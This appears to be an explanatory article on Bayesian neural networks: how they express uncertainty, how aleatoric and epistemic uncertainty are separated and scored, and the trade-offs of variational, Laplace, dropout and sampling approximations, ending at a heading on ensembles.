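# Bayesian neural networks: how far their uncertainty estimates can be trusted, and what they reveal about a network's workings

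## What a Bayesian neural network is and how it expresses uncertainty

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a class label or a forecast, using many adjustable numbers called weights. Ordinary training searches for one setting of the weights that fits a collection of examples. But many settings fit the same examples about equally well and still give different answers on a new input. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over these settings, which assigns each one a plausibility. The spread of their answers is used to estimate how uncertain the prediction is.

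Bayesian neural networks date from around 1990, and their appeal is practical. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, give the example of a model that is 95% confident in an incorrect class. People may not question its answer, but if the model reported high uncertainty, someone could step in before anyone acted on it. Researchers disagree about how far to trust the reported numbers, and much of the disagreement is about what exactly they measure.

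### Why one weight setting can be confident without data

An ordinary neural network classifier outputs probabilities. Its last layer computes a score for each class, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference z between the higher and lower scores, and the class with the higher score gets probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training pushes up the probability of the correct label for the training examples, but it doesn't directly constrain the output for other inputs.

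What happens elsewhere depends on the shape of the function, which is simple to describe for a common type of network built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of these units divides the input space into regions and computes an affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant) inside each. According to a lemma in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), an input multiplied by a larger and larger factor eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the score difference follows a straight line. Unless that line is flat, the difference grows without limit and the probability goes to 0 or 1, even if there are no training examples nearby. For example, if the difference grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the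 probability is 0.993 ten units past the point where the two scores tie, and 0.99995 at twenty units.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU networks almost always become highly confident on inputs far from their training data. However, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that inputs such as images have a bounded range, so no image can lie arbitrarily far from the training data and confidence on images cannot become arbitrarily high. Confidence on images can still be high enough to mislead.

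Far from the training examples, the outputs of two networks that fit those examples equally well may slope in opposite directions, so that one gives a class a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. Each prediction looks confident on its own, and only comparing them shows that the data didn't determine the answer.

### Bayes' rule for weights

The Bayesian approach makes that comparison systematic. Write w for the complete list of a network's weights and D for the training data, a set of inputs with their labels. Bayes' rule then gives

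$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}.$$

The prior p(w) is the distribution over weights that the designer assumes before seeing any data, often a bell curve centered on zero for each weight. The likelihood p(D | w) is the product of the probabilities that a network with weights w assigns to each training example's label. The posterior p(w | D) is the distribution over weights after updating the prior on the data. The denominator p(D), known as the evidence or marginal likelihood, is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and dividing by it makes the posterior's total probability one.

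Ordinary training is closely related to Bayesian inference. The logarithm of the posterior is the log-likelihood plus the log-prior plus a constant. With a bell-curve prior centred on zero, the log-prior is a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay. So a standard training run with weight decay climbs towards a peak of the posterior, but it keeps only the final weights and discards the rest of the distribution.

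To predict the label y of a new input x, a Bayesian neural network averages over the whole posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s).$$

Here p(y | x, w) is the output of the network with weights w, and the integral over all possible weight settings gives the predictive distribution. On the right, w₁ to w_S are S weight settings drawn at random from the posterior. The formula weights all S networks equally because more plausible settings are already drawn more often.

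Suppose, for example, that a network has only two possible weight settings, A and B, each with a prior probability of one half. If the training labels have probability 0.02 under A and 0.01 under B, the posterior is two thirds for A and one third for B. If A then outputs 0.9 for some class on a new input and B outputs 0.3, the predictive probability of that class is ⅔ × 0.9 + ⅓ × 0.3 = 0.7. A real network has millions of weights or more, and nobody can compute the integral exactly, so practitioners use approximations of varying quality.

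The method took shape in the early 1990s. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, derived error bars for a network's weights and outputs, and used the evidence, p(D), to compare networks. The evidence penalises models that are more flexible than the data warrant, and MacKay found that it correlated well with performance on new data when the model suited the problem. *The evidence framework applied to classification networks* argued that a classifier's outputs should be averaged over the posterior, and gave an approximation to this average that takes little computation. The approximation "moderates" the output of the single most probable network, and it improved performance.

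Neal (1994), in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, addressed two difficulties that remain central: computing the average and choosing the prior. Neal showed that hybrid Monte Carlo, now usually called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), computes the average better than methods that change the weights by simple random steps. HMC treats the weights as a moving particle and simulates its motion. The prior is difficult to choose because, in Neal's words, it "has no obvious relation to our prior knowledge". A doctor may have firm views about how the risk of a disease changes with age, but hardly anyone has a view about the value of an individual weight.

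### Weight space and function space

That second difficulty arises because beliefs about the world concern the functions a network computes, while the prior and the posterior are distributions over its weights. Weight space is the set of all weight settings, and function space is the set of input-output functions that those settings compute.

Many different weight settings compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, together with all their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs, and a layer of ten hidden units has 3,628,800 such orderings. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and its bias while halving its outgoing weights also leaves the outputs unchanged. A wide spread of weights may therefore correspond to very little disagreement between the functions they compute.

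Neal approached the problem of the prior by studying what a prior over weights implies about functions. As the number of hidden units goes to infinity, suitably scaled priors over weights approach well-understood distributions over functions. Some become Gaussian processes, in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint bell curve. Typical functions from these processes can be smooth or jagged, depending on the prior. In Neal's tests, large networks with such priors did well even on small data sets, contrary to the usual practice of using a smaller network when data are scarce.

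The predictive distribution depends on the functions that the weights compute. The integral uses w only through the output p(y | x, w), so two settings that compute the same function make the same contribution to it. Gillis and Trappenberg repeat the standard claim that with unlimited data the posterior concentrates and the uncertainty due to ignorance vanishes. This claim needs qualifying, because copies of a good network with their hidden units reordered fit any amount of data equally well, so the posterior need not concentrate on a single setting of the weights. With more data, plausible settings stop disagreeing in their predictions, at least on inputs of the kind the data cover.

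### Splitting the uncertainty in two

A predictive probability of 0.5 can arise because the input is ambiguous, and further training would not help. Uncertainty due to noise or ambiguity in the data is called aleatoric. The same probability can also arise because the networks that fit the data contradict one another. This uncertainty about which network is right is called epistemic, and more data would reduce it. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a ruler, whose readings stay noisy however often one repeats the measurement, and epistemic uncertainty with a classifier trained on a hundred dogs and one cat, which improves when trained on more cats.

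The standard way to put numbers on the two parts uses entropy. For a distribution that gives probability p_k to class k, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

measured in bits. It is zero when one class has probability one, and with two classes it peaks at 1 bit when both have probability 0.5. The entropy of the predictive distribution splits exactly into two terms:

$$H[p(y \mid x, D)] = \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H[p(y \mid x, w)]\big] + I(y; w \mid x, D).$$

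The left side is the total uncertainty. The expected entropy, which represents the aleatoric part, is the entropy of each sampled network's output, averaged over the samples. The remainder is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which represents the epistemic part. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when all the networks give the same probabilities. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) credits this use of the formula to Houlsby and colleagues (2011) and Depeweg and colleagues (2018), among others. The identity itself is a classical result in information theory.

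Suppose a classifier has to tell dogs from wolves, and its designer draws many networks from the posterior. For a badly blurred photograph, every network outputs a dog-probability of 0.5. For a photograph of a breed missing from the training set, half the networks output 0.99 and the other half 0.01. In both cases the average is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. On the blurred photograph, each network's own output also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero. On the unfamiliar breed, each network's own output has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, which leaves 0.92 bits of mutual information.

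| Photograph | Dog-probability across networks | Average | Total entropy (bits) | Expected entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 0.5 from all | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar breed | 0.99 from half, 0.01 from half | 0.5 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Husky in snow | 0.01 from all | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

Mutual information is also the amount one would expect to learn about the weights from being told the label, as the lecture slides *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty* point out. If the designer is told that the unfamiliar breed is a dog, the networks that output 0.99 go from half of the posterior probability to 99% of it. A label for the blurred photograph would not change these shares, since every network gave it the same probability. People choosing which examples to pay an annotator to label therefore often pick those with high mutual information.

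The husky is a dog, but suppose that nearly all the wolves in the training set stood in snow, and every plausible network has learned to treat snow as a sign of wolf. All of them output 0.99 for wolf. The total entropy is low and the mutual information is zero, even though every network is wrong. Mutual information measures disagreement among the networks that are plausible under the posterior, so it tracks error only to the extent that those networks fail in different ways.

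Part of the reason, as *Decoupling of neural network calibration measures* (2024) notes, is that the split takes the network's architecture as given, and the distribution over weights leaves out uncertainty about the model itself. The data can also be a cause, as with the snow. In an example with real images, Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and showed it pictures of clothing, using an approximation to Bayesian averaging that takes little compute. For some of the clothing, the predictive entropy was very low. Mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, so it must have been low for those pictures too.

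This measure cannot capture epistemic uncertainty in an ordinary network. The network has only one weight setting, so there are no other predictions to compare with its own, and the mutual information is zero by construction, as *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) observes. All the entropy in its output therefore counts as aleatoric.

When the output is a number rather than a class, variance replaces entropy. If one network predicts 10 and another 14, each with a noise variance of 1, the aleatoric part is the average noise variance (1) and the epistemic part is the variance of the two predictions (4). With either measure, the split depends on the choice of model. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as aleatoric under one set of input features and epistemic under another. Several researchers have also objected to mutual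 information as a measure of ignorance.

### How researchers score uncertainty estimates

Nobody can look up the true uncertainty of a prediction, so researchers score the estimates indirectly. Three yardsticks dominate.

Log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, computed on test examples that it did not train on. Higher is better, though many papers report the negative, where lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating exactly the probabilities they believe. It therefore rewards both calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and sharpness, how far the predictions move from 0.5 when the evidence allows. Because the score is a single number, it doesn't show whether a model did well by being accurate or by being cautious. Confident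 errors also weigh heavily. The penalty for the husky is 6.6 bits, as much as for 450 correct predictions made at 0.99. Nor does the score distinguish between sources of uncertainty. The blurred photograph and the unfamiliar breed each receive a penalty of 1 bit, whatever their true labels.

Expected calibration error (ECE) looks at calibration alone. The tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence, the probability of the predicted class, and in each bin compares the average confidence with the share of correct answers:

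$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|.$$

N is the number of predictions, n_b the number in bin b, acc(b) the share of them that are correct, and conf(b) their average confidence. If a model makes 1,000 predictions at 0.9 confidence and gets 800 right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1. The ECE depends on how many bins the tester chooses, and a model can have a low ECE without being useful. For example, a model that always outputs 0.5 on an evenly balanced two-class problem has an ECE of zero, but its outputs don't help tell the classes apart. Errors can also cancel inside a bin. If a model makes 1,000 predictions at 0.9 confidence and gets all of one half right but only 80% of the other half, the bin's accuracy is 90% and the gap is zero, even though the model is overconfident on the second half.

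Testers usually compute both scores on data that resemble the training set. A model that scores well there may score poorly under distribution shift, when the inputs in use differ from the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that calibration on familiar data is a weak predictor of calibration under shift. Some benchmarks therefore corrupt standard test images by increasing amounts, so that testers can track how accuracy and calibration change.

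For inputs unlike the training data, the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The tester takes a set of familiar inputs and a set of unfamiliar ones, such as photographs of everyday objects and of house numbers, and gives each input an uncertainty score, such as its mutual information. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

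AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. Halving every score leaves it unchanged, so a high value doesn't show that the scores are meaningful as probabilities or where to set the alarm. The value also depends on which unfamiliar inputs the tester chose. House numbers look very little like animals or lorries, but a new breed of dog looks a lot like the old ones and may be much harder to detect. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also different from detecting errors. A network can classify the new breed correctly, making the alarm unnecessary, and it can misclassify a husky in snow that differs from its training photographs only in the label.

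## The case for averaging over the posterior, and how it is approximated

In the earlier example with two weight settings, ordinary training would keep the more probable one and report 0.9 for the class, while the Bayesian average was 0.7. The case for Bayesian neural networks rests mostly on this averaging. Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, treats it as more distinctive of the approach than the prior or even Bayes' rule. A flat prior, which favours no weight setting over any other, has no effect on which network fits best, but averaging all the settings in proportion to their likelihood still gives different predictions from that network. Conversely, training that uses a prior only to find the peak of the posterior is, in Wilson's words, "not at all Bayesian".

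### The argument from underspecification

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe ordinary training as a crude Bayesian approximation. It replaces the posterior with a point mass, which puts all the probability on the one weight setting where training ended. This loses little if the posterior has a single sharp peak, or if all the plausible settings make the same predictions. Wilson and Izmailov argue that neural networks rarely meet either condition. The data usually leave a network underspecified, meaning that many settings fit about equally well but represent different explanations of the data. They cite Garipov and colleagues (2018), who found long valleys of low loss connecting separately trained networks. Networks along a valley all perform well but make different predictions on test data. Their disagreement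 shows how much the data left undetermined, and keeping only one network discards that information. Wilson blames much of the overconfidence of ordinary classifiers on this loss of information.

A short calculation shows why averaging helps when networks disagree. Let p_s be the probability that network s gives to the correct label. Because the logarithm curves downwards,

$$\log\Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_s\Big) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log p_s .$$

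The averaged prediction's log-likelihood is therefore never worse than the networks' average log-likelihood. For the unfamiliar dog breed, on which the networks split evenly, the averaged prediction has a loss (negative log-likelihood) of 1 bit. Picking one of these networks at random gives a loss of 0.01 bits half the time and 6.6 bits the other half, or 3.3 bits on average.

The inequality doesn't guarantee that the average beats the best single network. It also holds for any collection of networks, so it supports averaging in general rather than Bayes' rule in particular. Wilson accepts this and counts an ensemble of separately trained networks as approximate Bayesian averaging.

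The same outlook leads Wilson and Izmailov to accept models with far more weights than data points. Their example compares three models of monthly airline passenger numbers: a straight line, a cubic, and a polynomial of degree 10,000. Though most people avoid the third for fear of overfitting, Wilson and Izmailov prefer it because some setting of its coefficients probably describes reality better than any line or cubic could. They require the prior over coefficients to make sensible curves more probable than wild ones.

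Critics object that nobody knows the right prior for a network's weights. Wilson replies that every modelling choice is imperfect, and that the alternative, ignoring uncertainty about the weights, amounts to putting all the probability on a single setting of them, which is a stronger assumption than even a rough bell curve. This is a good reply to someone who would otherwise ignore uncertainty, but a weaker one to someone who would use the same computing power to train a larger network or to train on more data.

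Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), a group of 25 that included Wilson, took up that comparison in *Position* and argued that large-scale AI needs Bayesian methods more than earlier systems did. They open with a test from January 2024, in which they gave two chatbots a standard text code for sulfuric acid and asked whether its name was "osmium tetroxide". Bing Chat said yes and reported 100% confidence, and Llama 2 said yes and reported 90%. The example shows that chatbots can be confident and wrong, but it doesn't show that averaging would solve the problem, since every plausible network might have learned the same error, as with the husky in snow.

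They also argue that uncertainty estimates can guide decisions. A hospital could use them to pass uncertain cases to a doctor, and a chemist could use them to choose what is likely to be the most informative experiment. They expect prior knowledge to matter when data are scarce, for instance when someone adapts a large model to a small, specialised data set. But they name the computation required as the main obstacle. They write that quantifying uncertainty should take no more computing power than making a single prediction, because otherwise that power might do more good if used to improve the model's predictions directly.

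### Mean-field variational inference

Variational inference turns the search for the posterior into an optimisation problem. The designer chooses a family of simple distributions q(w) and looks for the member closest to the posterior. In the mean-field version, each weight has its own bell curve, independent of the others:

$$q(w)=\prod_{j}\mathcal N(w_j;\,\mu_j,\sigma_j^2).$$

The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q(w) − log p(w)], which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Nobody can compute the divergence from q to the posterior directly, because the posterior contains the intractable evidence p(D). Substituting Bayes' rule gets around this:

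$$\log p(D)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_{q}[\log p(D\mid w)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)}_{\text{objective}}+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big).$$

The left side doesn't depend on q, so any change to q that raises the objective must lower the last term, the distance to the posterior, by the same amount. Since that distance is never negative, the objective can't exceed log p(D), which is why researchers call it the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Its first part is higher when networks drawn from q fit the data better, and its second part subtracts a penalty that grows as q moves away from the prior.

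Training is much like that of an ordinary network. At each step the program draws a random number ε_j from a standard bell curve for every weight, sets w_j = μ_j + σ_jε_j, runs the network on a small batch of examples (a mini-batch), and adjusts each μ_j and σ_j in the direction that raises the objective. Each weight needs two numbers instead of one. Gillis and Trappenberg list this doubling and the extra computation in training and prediction as the method's main drawbacks.

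Treating the weights as independent can make the mean-field fit much too narrow. Suppose the posterior gives two weights a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.99. The best mean-field fit gives each a variance of only 0.02, because wider independent bell curves would cover many combinations that the posterior makes very unlikely. The variance of the weights' sum is then 0.04 instead of 3.98, so a prediction that depends on the sum will be far too confident. The fit also tends to cover one cluster of good settings and miss the others. In a small regression problem, Wilson and Izmailov found mean-field predictions far too confident in the gaps between groups of data points, and drawing more samples didn't help.

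### Low-rank variational networks

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, tried to reduce the doubling and the independence problem together. A network stores most of its weights in matrices. In place of a full matrix W with m rows and n columns, their method learns two thin ones, A with m rows and B with n rows, each with only r columns, and sets

$$W=AB^{\top},\qquad W_{ij}=\sum_{k=1}^{r}A_{ik}B_{jk}.$$

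It then applies mean-field inference to the entries of A and B. A full matrix needs 2mn numbers for its means and spreads, while the two factors need 2r(m + n). With m = n = 512 and r = 16, the factors need 32,768 numbers instead of 524,288. The entries of A and B are independent, but a change in one entry of A shifts a whole row of W, so the entries of W vary together, which ordinary mean-field inference doesn't allow.

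In exchange, the method assumes that a matrix of rank r is good enough. It gives zero probability to every matrix of higher rank, which includes almost all matrices of the same size. The effect on the loss depends on the singular values of the ideal matrix, which measure how strongly it acts in each of its independent directions. Toure and Stephens prove that, for a single layer, using the best rank-r matrix increases the loss by at most a constant times the square root of the sum of the squared singular values beyond the first r. If these values shrink quickly, as they did in the text network Toure and Stephens tested, the increase is small.

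They measured resource use on a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The ordinary version of this network has 9.9 million weights.

| Method | Parameters (millions) | Peak memory (MB) | Time per epoch (s) | Full training (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank | 1.47 | 357.5 | 5.88 | 8.2 |
| Mean-field, full matrices | 19.84 | 721.1 | 6.45 | 23.1 |
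| Ensemble of five networks | 49.61 | 670.1 | 18.99 | 64.7 |

In a controlled comparison, the low-rank method cut the number of parameters thirteenfold relative to full mean-field inference, but it only halved memory and reduced the time per epoch (one pass through the training data) by 9%. One likely reason is that training still builds most of the full matrices from their factors before using them. On smaller networks, the method barely sped up training. The user also has to tune the rank and the weight on the KL penalty. The ensemble still had a clearly better log-likelihood on this task. Toure and Stephens suggest combining several low-rank networks to close that gap, which would again multiply the time and memory needed.

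In McGill University's *McGill researchers develop a more efficient way to identify when AI responses* (2026), the lead author says the results suggest that uncertainty-aware AI can be practical even for the large systems now in use. The three networks in the paper are much smaller, so the experiments don't test whether the approach scales to those systems.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that someone has already trained. Call its weights ŵ and suppose that they sit at a peak of the posterior. At a peak the slope is zero, so near ŵ the log-posterior is roughly a constant minus a quadratic:

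$$\log p(w\mid D)\approx \log p(\hat w\mid D)-\tfrac12 (w-\hat w)^{\top}H\,(w-\hat w),\qquad H=-\nabla^2_w\log p(w\mid D)\big|_{w=\hat w}.$$

The matrix H, known as the Hessian, records how sharply the log-posterior curves in every direction. The exponential of a quadratic is a bell curve, so the approximation is

$$q(w)=\mathcal N\big(w;\;\hat w,\;H^{-1}\big).$$

The covariance is the inverse of the curvature, so if the curvature along some direction is 4, the variance in that direction is 1/4. In directions where the log-posterior is nearly flat, the data have barely constrained the weights and the bell curve is wide.

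Unlike mean-field inference, the full version keeps all the correlations between weights, but H has one entry for every pair of weights. For an image classifier with 11.2 million weights, this comes to about 125 trillion entries, or some 500 terabytes at four bytes each. Practitioners therefore replace H with a compact approximation built layer by layer, or treat only the last layer as uncertain and leave the rest fixed. In those forms the method is among the least computationally demanding. Papamarkou and colleagues estimate that it adds no computation during training and the equivalent of a few epochs afterwards. A related method called SWAG fits a bell curve to the weights reached at successive points near the end of training. It adds little training time but can take a lot of memory. On the film reviews, Toure and Stephens' version of SWAG stored 208 million numbers, about 21 times the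 size of the network.

The bell curve describes only the area around one peak. Even there, the true posterior may have a different shape, in which case sampled networks can perform much worse than the original and make the predictions underconfident. A common remedy is to replace the network with its linear approximation around ŵ. Papamarkou and colleagues consider it arguably a more basic flaw that the result depends on how one writes the parameters. For example, a bell curve over a positive quantity is a different distribution from a bell curve over its logarithm.

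### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a common training technique that switches off a random set of a network's units at every step, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. The user normally turns it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani introduced in 2016, the user leaves it on, runs the same input through the network perhaps 20 or 50 times, and averages the outputs. Each run switches off different units, so each is in effect a different network, and the spread of the outputs serves as the measure of uncertainty.

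Dropout training with weight decay is linked to Bayesian inference because it approximately maximises a variational objective of the kind given above. Here, the distribution q randomly sets each unit's outgoing weights either to their trained values or all to zero. With a dropout rate of 0.1, they are all zero a tenth of the time.

The method is popular because it needs no extra parameters and no change to training, and many existing networks already use dropout. But the form of q is very restrictive, and in the basic version the designer sets the dropout rate by hand, so the same share of units is dropped whether there are a hundred training examples or a million. The trained weights can adapt to this rate, but nothing makes the dropout noise itself shrink as evidence accumulates, whereas a posterior should narrow.

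### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The methods described so far fit a distribution with a convenient shape to the posterior. Sampling methods instead generate a chain of weight settings, without assuming any shape. Each setting is made from the one before by a rule chosen so that, in the long run, the chain visits every region in proportion to its posterior probability.

In HMC, the weights move like a particle whose potential energy is U(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w), so good weight settings lie in valleys. The evidence p(D) would only add a constant to U, which means the sampler never has to compute it. For each new sample, the program first draws a random momentum r, which acts as a kick in a random direction. It then simulates the motion in many small steps of size ε:

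$$r\leftarrow r-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\varepsilon r,\qquad r\leftarrow r-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w).$$

If the motion were simulated exactly, the total energy E = U(w) + ½‖r‖² would stay constant. The finite step size introduces small errors, so the program accepts the position at the end of the path with probability min(1, exp(E_old − E_new)) and otherwise repeats the old one. This test corrects for those errors entirely. Because the particle travels a long way between samples, successive samples are much less alike than those from a random walk.

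In HMC, every gradient ∇U requires a pass through the whole training set. Ordinary training makes many updates in one such pass, and a full run may take a few hundred passes. The No-U-Turn Sampler, a widely used variant of HMC, chooses the length of each path automatically and by default allows up to 1,024 gradients per sample. At that limit, a single sample takes as much computing as several training runs. Energy errors also grow with the number of weights, so larger networks need smaller steps to keep the acceptance rate up. Researchers therefore use HMC mainly as a reference for checking methods that need less computing. Even as a reference it is imperfect, because a chain of realistic length may never cross from one cluster of good settings to another.

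### Stochastic-gradient Langevin sampling

Welling and Teh proposed a much cheaper sampler in 2011. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) estimates the gradient from a mini-batch of B of the N training examples, as ordinary training does, and adds random noise to every update:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac{\varepsilon_t}{2}\Big(\nabla\log p(w_t)+\frac{N}{B}\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}\nabla\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w_t)\Big)+\sqrt{\varepsilon_t}\,z_t,\qquad z_t\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

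Without the last term, this is ordinary training, and the weights would move toward a peak and stay near it. The noise keeps pushing them away, and when it is correctly balanced against the pull toward the peak, the weights follow the posterior distribution.

Steps small enough to be accurate make the method slow, as an example with a single weight shows. Suppose the weight's posterior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. With exact gradients and a step size of ε = 0.1, the samples settle at a variance of 1.03, which is nearly right. If mini-batch gradients scatter around the true gradient with a variance of 100, the samples settle at a variance of 3.6, which is far too wide. Cutting ε to 0.001 brings the variance back to 1.03, but the chain then needs about 2,000 steps to move away from its starting point instead of 20.

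Real gradient noise is also stronger in some directions than in others, and it varies as the weights change. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, tested samplers on ten-dimensional problems with known answers. On a stretched bell curve, SGLD's squared error in estimating the spread was 0.033 when the noise was equal in all directions, and ten times that when the noise varied with position.

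Each SGLD step takes about as much computation as a training step, and the method scales to any network that people can train. It needs more steps than training does because it has to keep sampling after it reaches a region of good weights. In 2024, Papamarkou and colleagues still considered this family of samplers computationally demanding for deep learning and slow to converge.

### Chains that start from trained networks

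Samplers waste much of their effort on finding a good region in the first place, which ordinary training does quickly. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, therefore let training do that part:

1. Train several networks from different random starts.
2. Start one chain at each trained network and run 50,000 warm-up steps, during which the program tunes the sampler's settings.
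3. Run another 10,000 steps and keep every tenth network, or every hundredth to save memory. This leaves 1,000 or 100 samples per chain.

The sampler resembles HMC, but its particle moves at constant speed and only changes direction. With u for the direction of travel and d for the number of weights, the motion follows

$$dw=u\,dt,\qquad du=(I-uu^{\top})\Big(\frac{\nabla\log p(w\mid D)}{d-1}\,dt+\eta\,dW\Big).$$

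The gradient bends the path towards more probable weights, and the random term dW, with strength η, stops the path from repeating itself. The factor in front removes any push along the current direction, which keeps the speed fixed.

Sommer and colleagues dropped HMC's acceptance test. They distinguish three sources of error in any such sampler: a bad starting point, a finite step size, and a limited number of samples. They argue that in large networks the acceptance test removes the step-size error but worsens the other two, because it forces the sampler to take tiny steps. Without the test, a moderately small step still makes the step-size error negligible. Each step takes two gradient evaluations, and a chain always uses 120,000 in total, whereas the No-U-Turn Sampler needed around 1.1 million in the same setting.

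On a bicycle-hire data set, training the ensemble took 5.7 minutes and the new sampler added 5.4, while the No-U-Turn Sampler would have added 48. On a larger protein data set, the figures were 12, 20 and 153 minutes. On a tiny set of yacht measurements, the new sampler took four times as long as training and slightly longer than the No-U-Turn Sampler. All these networks had just two hidden layers of 16 units, and computing each gradient still required the whole training set.

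The 2026 version by Sommer, Diao and colleagues works with mini-batches, using their randomness in place of added noise. It rescales the gradients so that this noise is more nearly equal in all directions, and undoes any step with an unusually large energy error. They applied it to the 11.2-million-weight image classifier mentioned above, running eight chains of 15,000 steps with 512 images per step. Each chain therefore made the equivalent of about 154 passes through the 50,000 training images, which is within the range of an ordinary training run.

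In *Position*, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) use results like these to argue that researchers should stop refining restrictive approximations and work on sampling instead. They say that once each chain has a good starting point, sampling takes roughly as long as the training that produced that starting point, whereas it used to take 10 or 100 times as long. Rügamer also co-wrote the 2024 paper, which was more cautious about how much computation sampling requires.

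Their claim of parity is that sampling takes about as much computing as training an ensemble. Someone who now trains one network and wants ten chains must first train ten networks and then use about as much computing again for sampling, roughly twenty times the original amount in total. Sommer and Rügamer respond that chains can run in parallel and that even one is useful. In their test on aerofoil noise data, a single chain matched the log-likelihood of an ensemble of 35 networks and took less time. The network in that test had about 700 weights, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

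Averaging the chains may also not give the posterior average that Bayes' rule prescribes, even if each chain samples its own surroundings perfectly. Sommer and Rügamer acknowledge that in networks of this size a chain stays close to where it began. The final average gives every chain equal weight, although one region may hold far more posterior probability than another. They suggest better ways to weight the chains as a topic for research.

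### The cost of using the samples

More efficient sampling does not reduce the computation needed for prediction, because every network in the average must process the input separately. Sommer and Rügamer call this the key practical bottleneck once sampling is efficient. They estimate that prediction with recent sampled networks can take up to 1,000 times as long as with a single network, even when the work is spread over ten processor cores. Ten chains of 1,000 samples each, as in the aerofoil test, require 10,000 runs for every batch of inputs, which ten cores can complete in 1,000 rounds.

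The methods also differ in how much they store. The table gives rough figures for the classifier with 11.2 million weights, at four bytes per number.

| Method | Storage | Work per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 45 MB | one run |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 45 MB | one run per sample, often 20 to 50 |
| Mean-field inference | 90 MB | one run per sample |
| Laplace, last layer only | 150 MB | one run, then cheap draws of the last layer |
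| Eight chains, 100 samples each | 36 GB | 800 runs |

The user can draw as many networks from a fitted distribution as time allows without using more storage, whereas each extra network from a sampler takes up more space. Papamarkou and colleagues set the standard that uncertainty should require no more computing resources than a plain prediction. Last-layer Laplace comes close to meeting it, but sampling falls far short.

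Sommer and Rügamer hope to close the gap by distillation, which means compressing a large set of samples into a small set that predicts about as well, though this is still mostly a research programme. They object to the usual shortcut of keeping only every hundredth network, because it discards samples without regard to what they contribute. They advise saving nearly everything, since disk storage is cheap, and choosing later which samples to use, since estimating an average takes fewer samples than estimating a rare extreme.

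They also answer two common criticisms. One is that nobody can tell whether a chain has run long enough to represent the posterior. They concede that no one can guarantee convergence for a large network on a realistic budget, and that sampling "clearly remains an approximate method". The usual checks don't help much. Comparing weights between chains is uninformative when many settings compute the same function, and comparing predictions can favour chains that agree, when the aim was variety. They defend sampling because it still predicts better than the alternatives in many tests. The traditional reason for preferring sampling was that it gives the exact posterior if run for long enough. If no one can run it for that long, the case for it has to rest on measured performance, as it does for any other method.

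The other criticism is that no one could store many copies of a model the size of GPT-5. Sommer and Rügamer reply that an organisation able to train such a model can also afford to store several copies, and that no one else could train it anyway. Their proposals are mainly for networks with up to tens of millions of weights, and for larger models they suggest sampling only a small part of the weights. Their reply is reasonable for disk space, but the copies also have to run, and a model that fills a cluster of processors leaves no room for the others. Papamarkou and colleagues had noted two years earlier that even the leading companies were short of processors for training a single large model, and that parallel computing alone would therefore not solve the problem.

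## The case for ensembles and other alternatives

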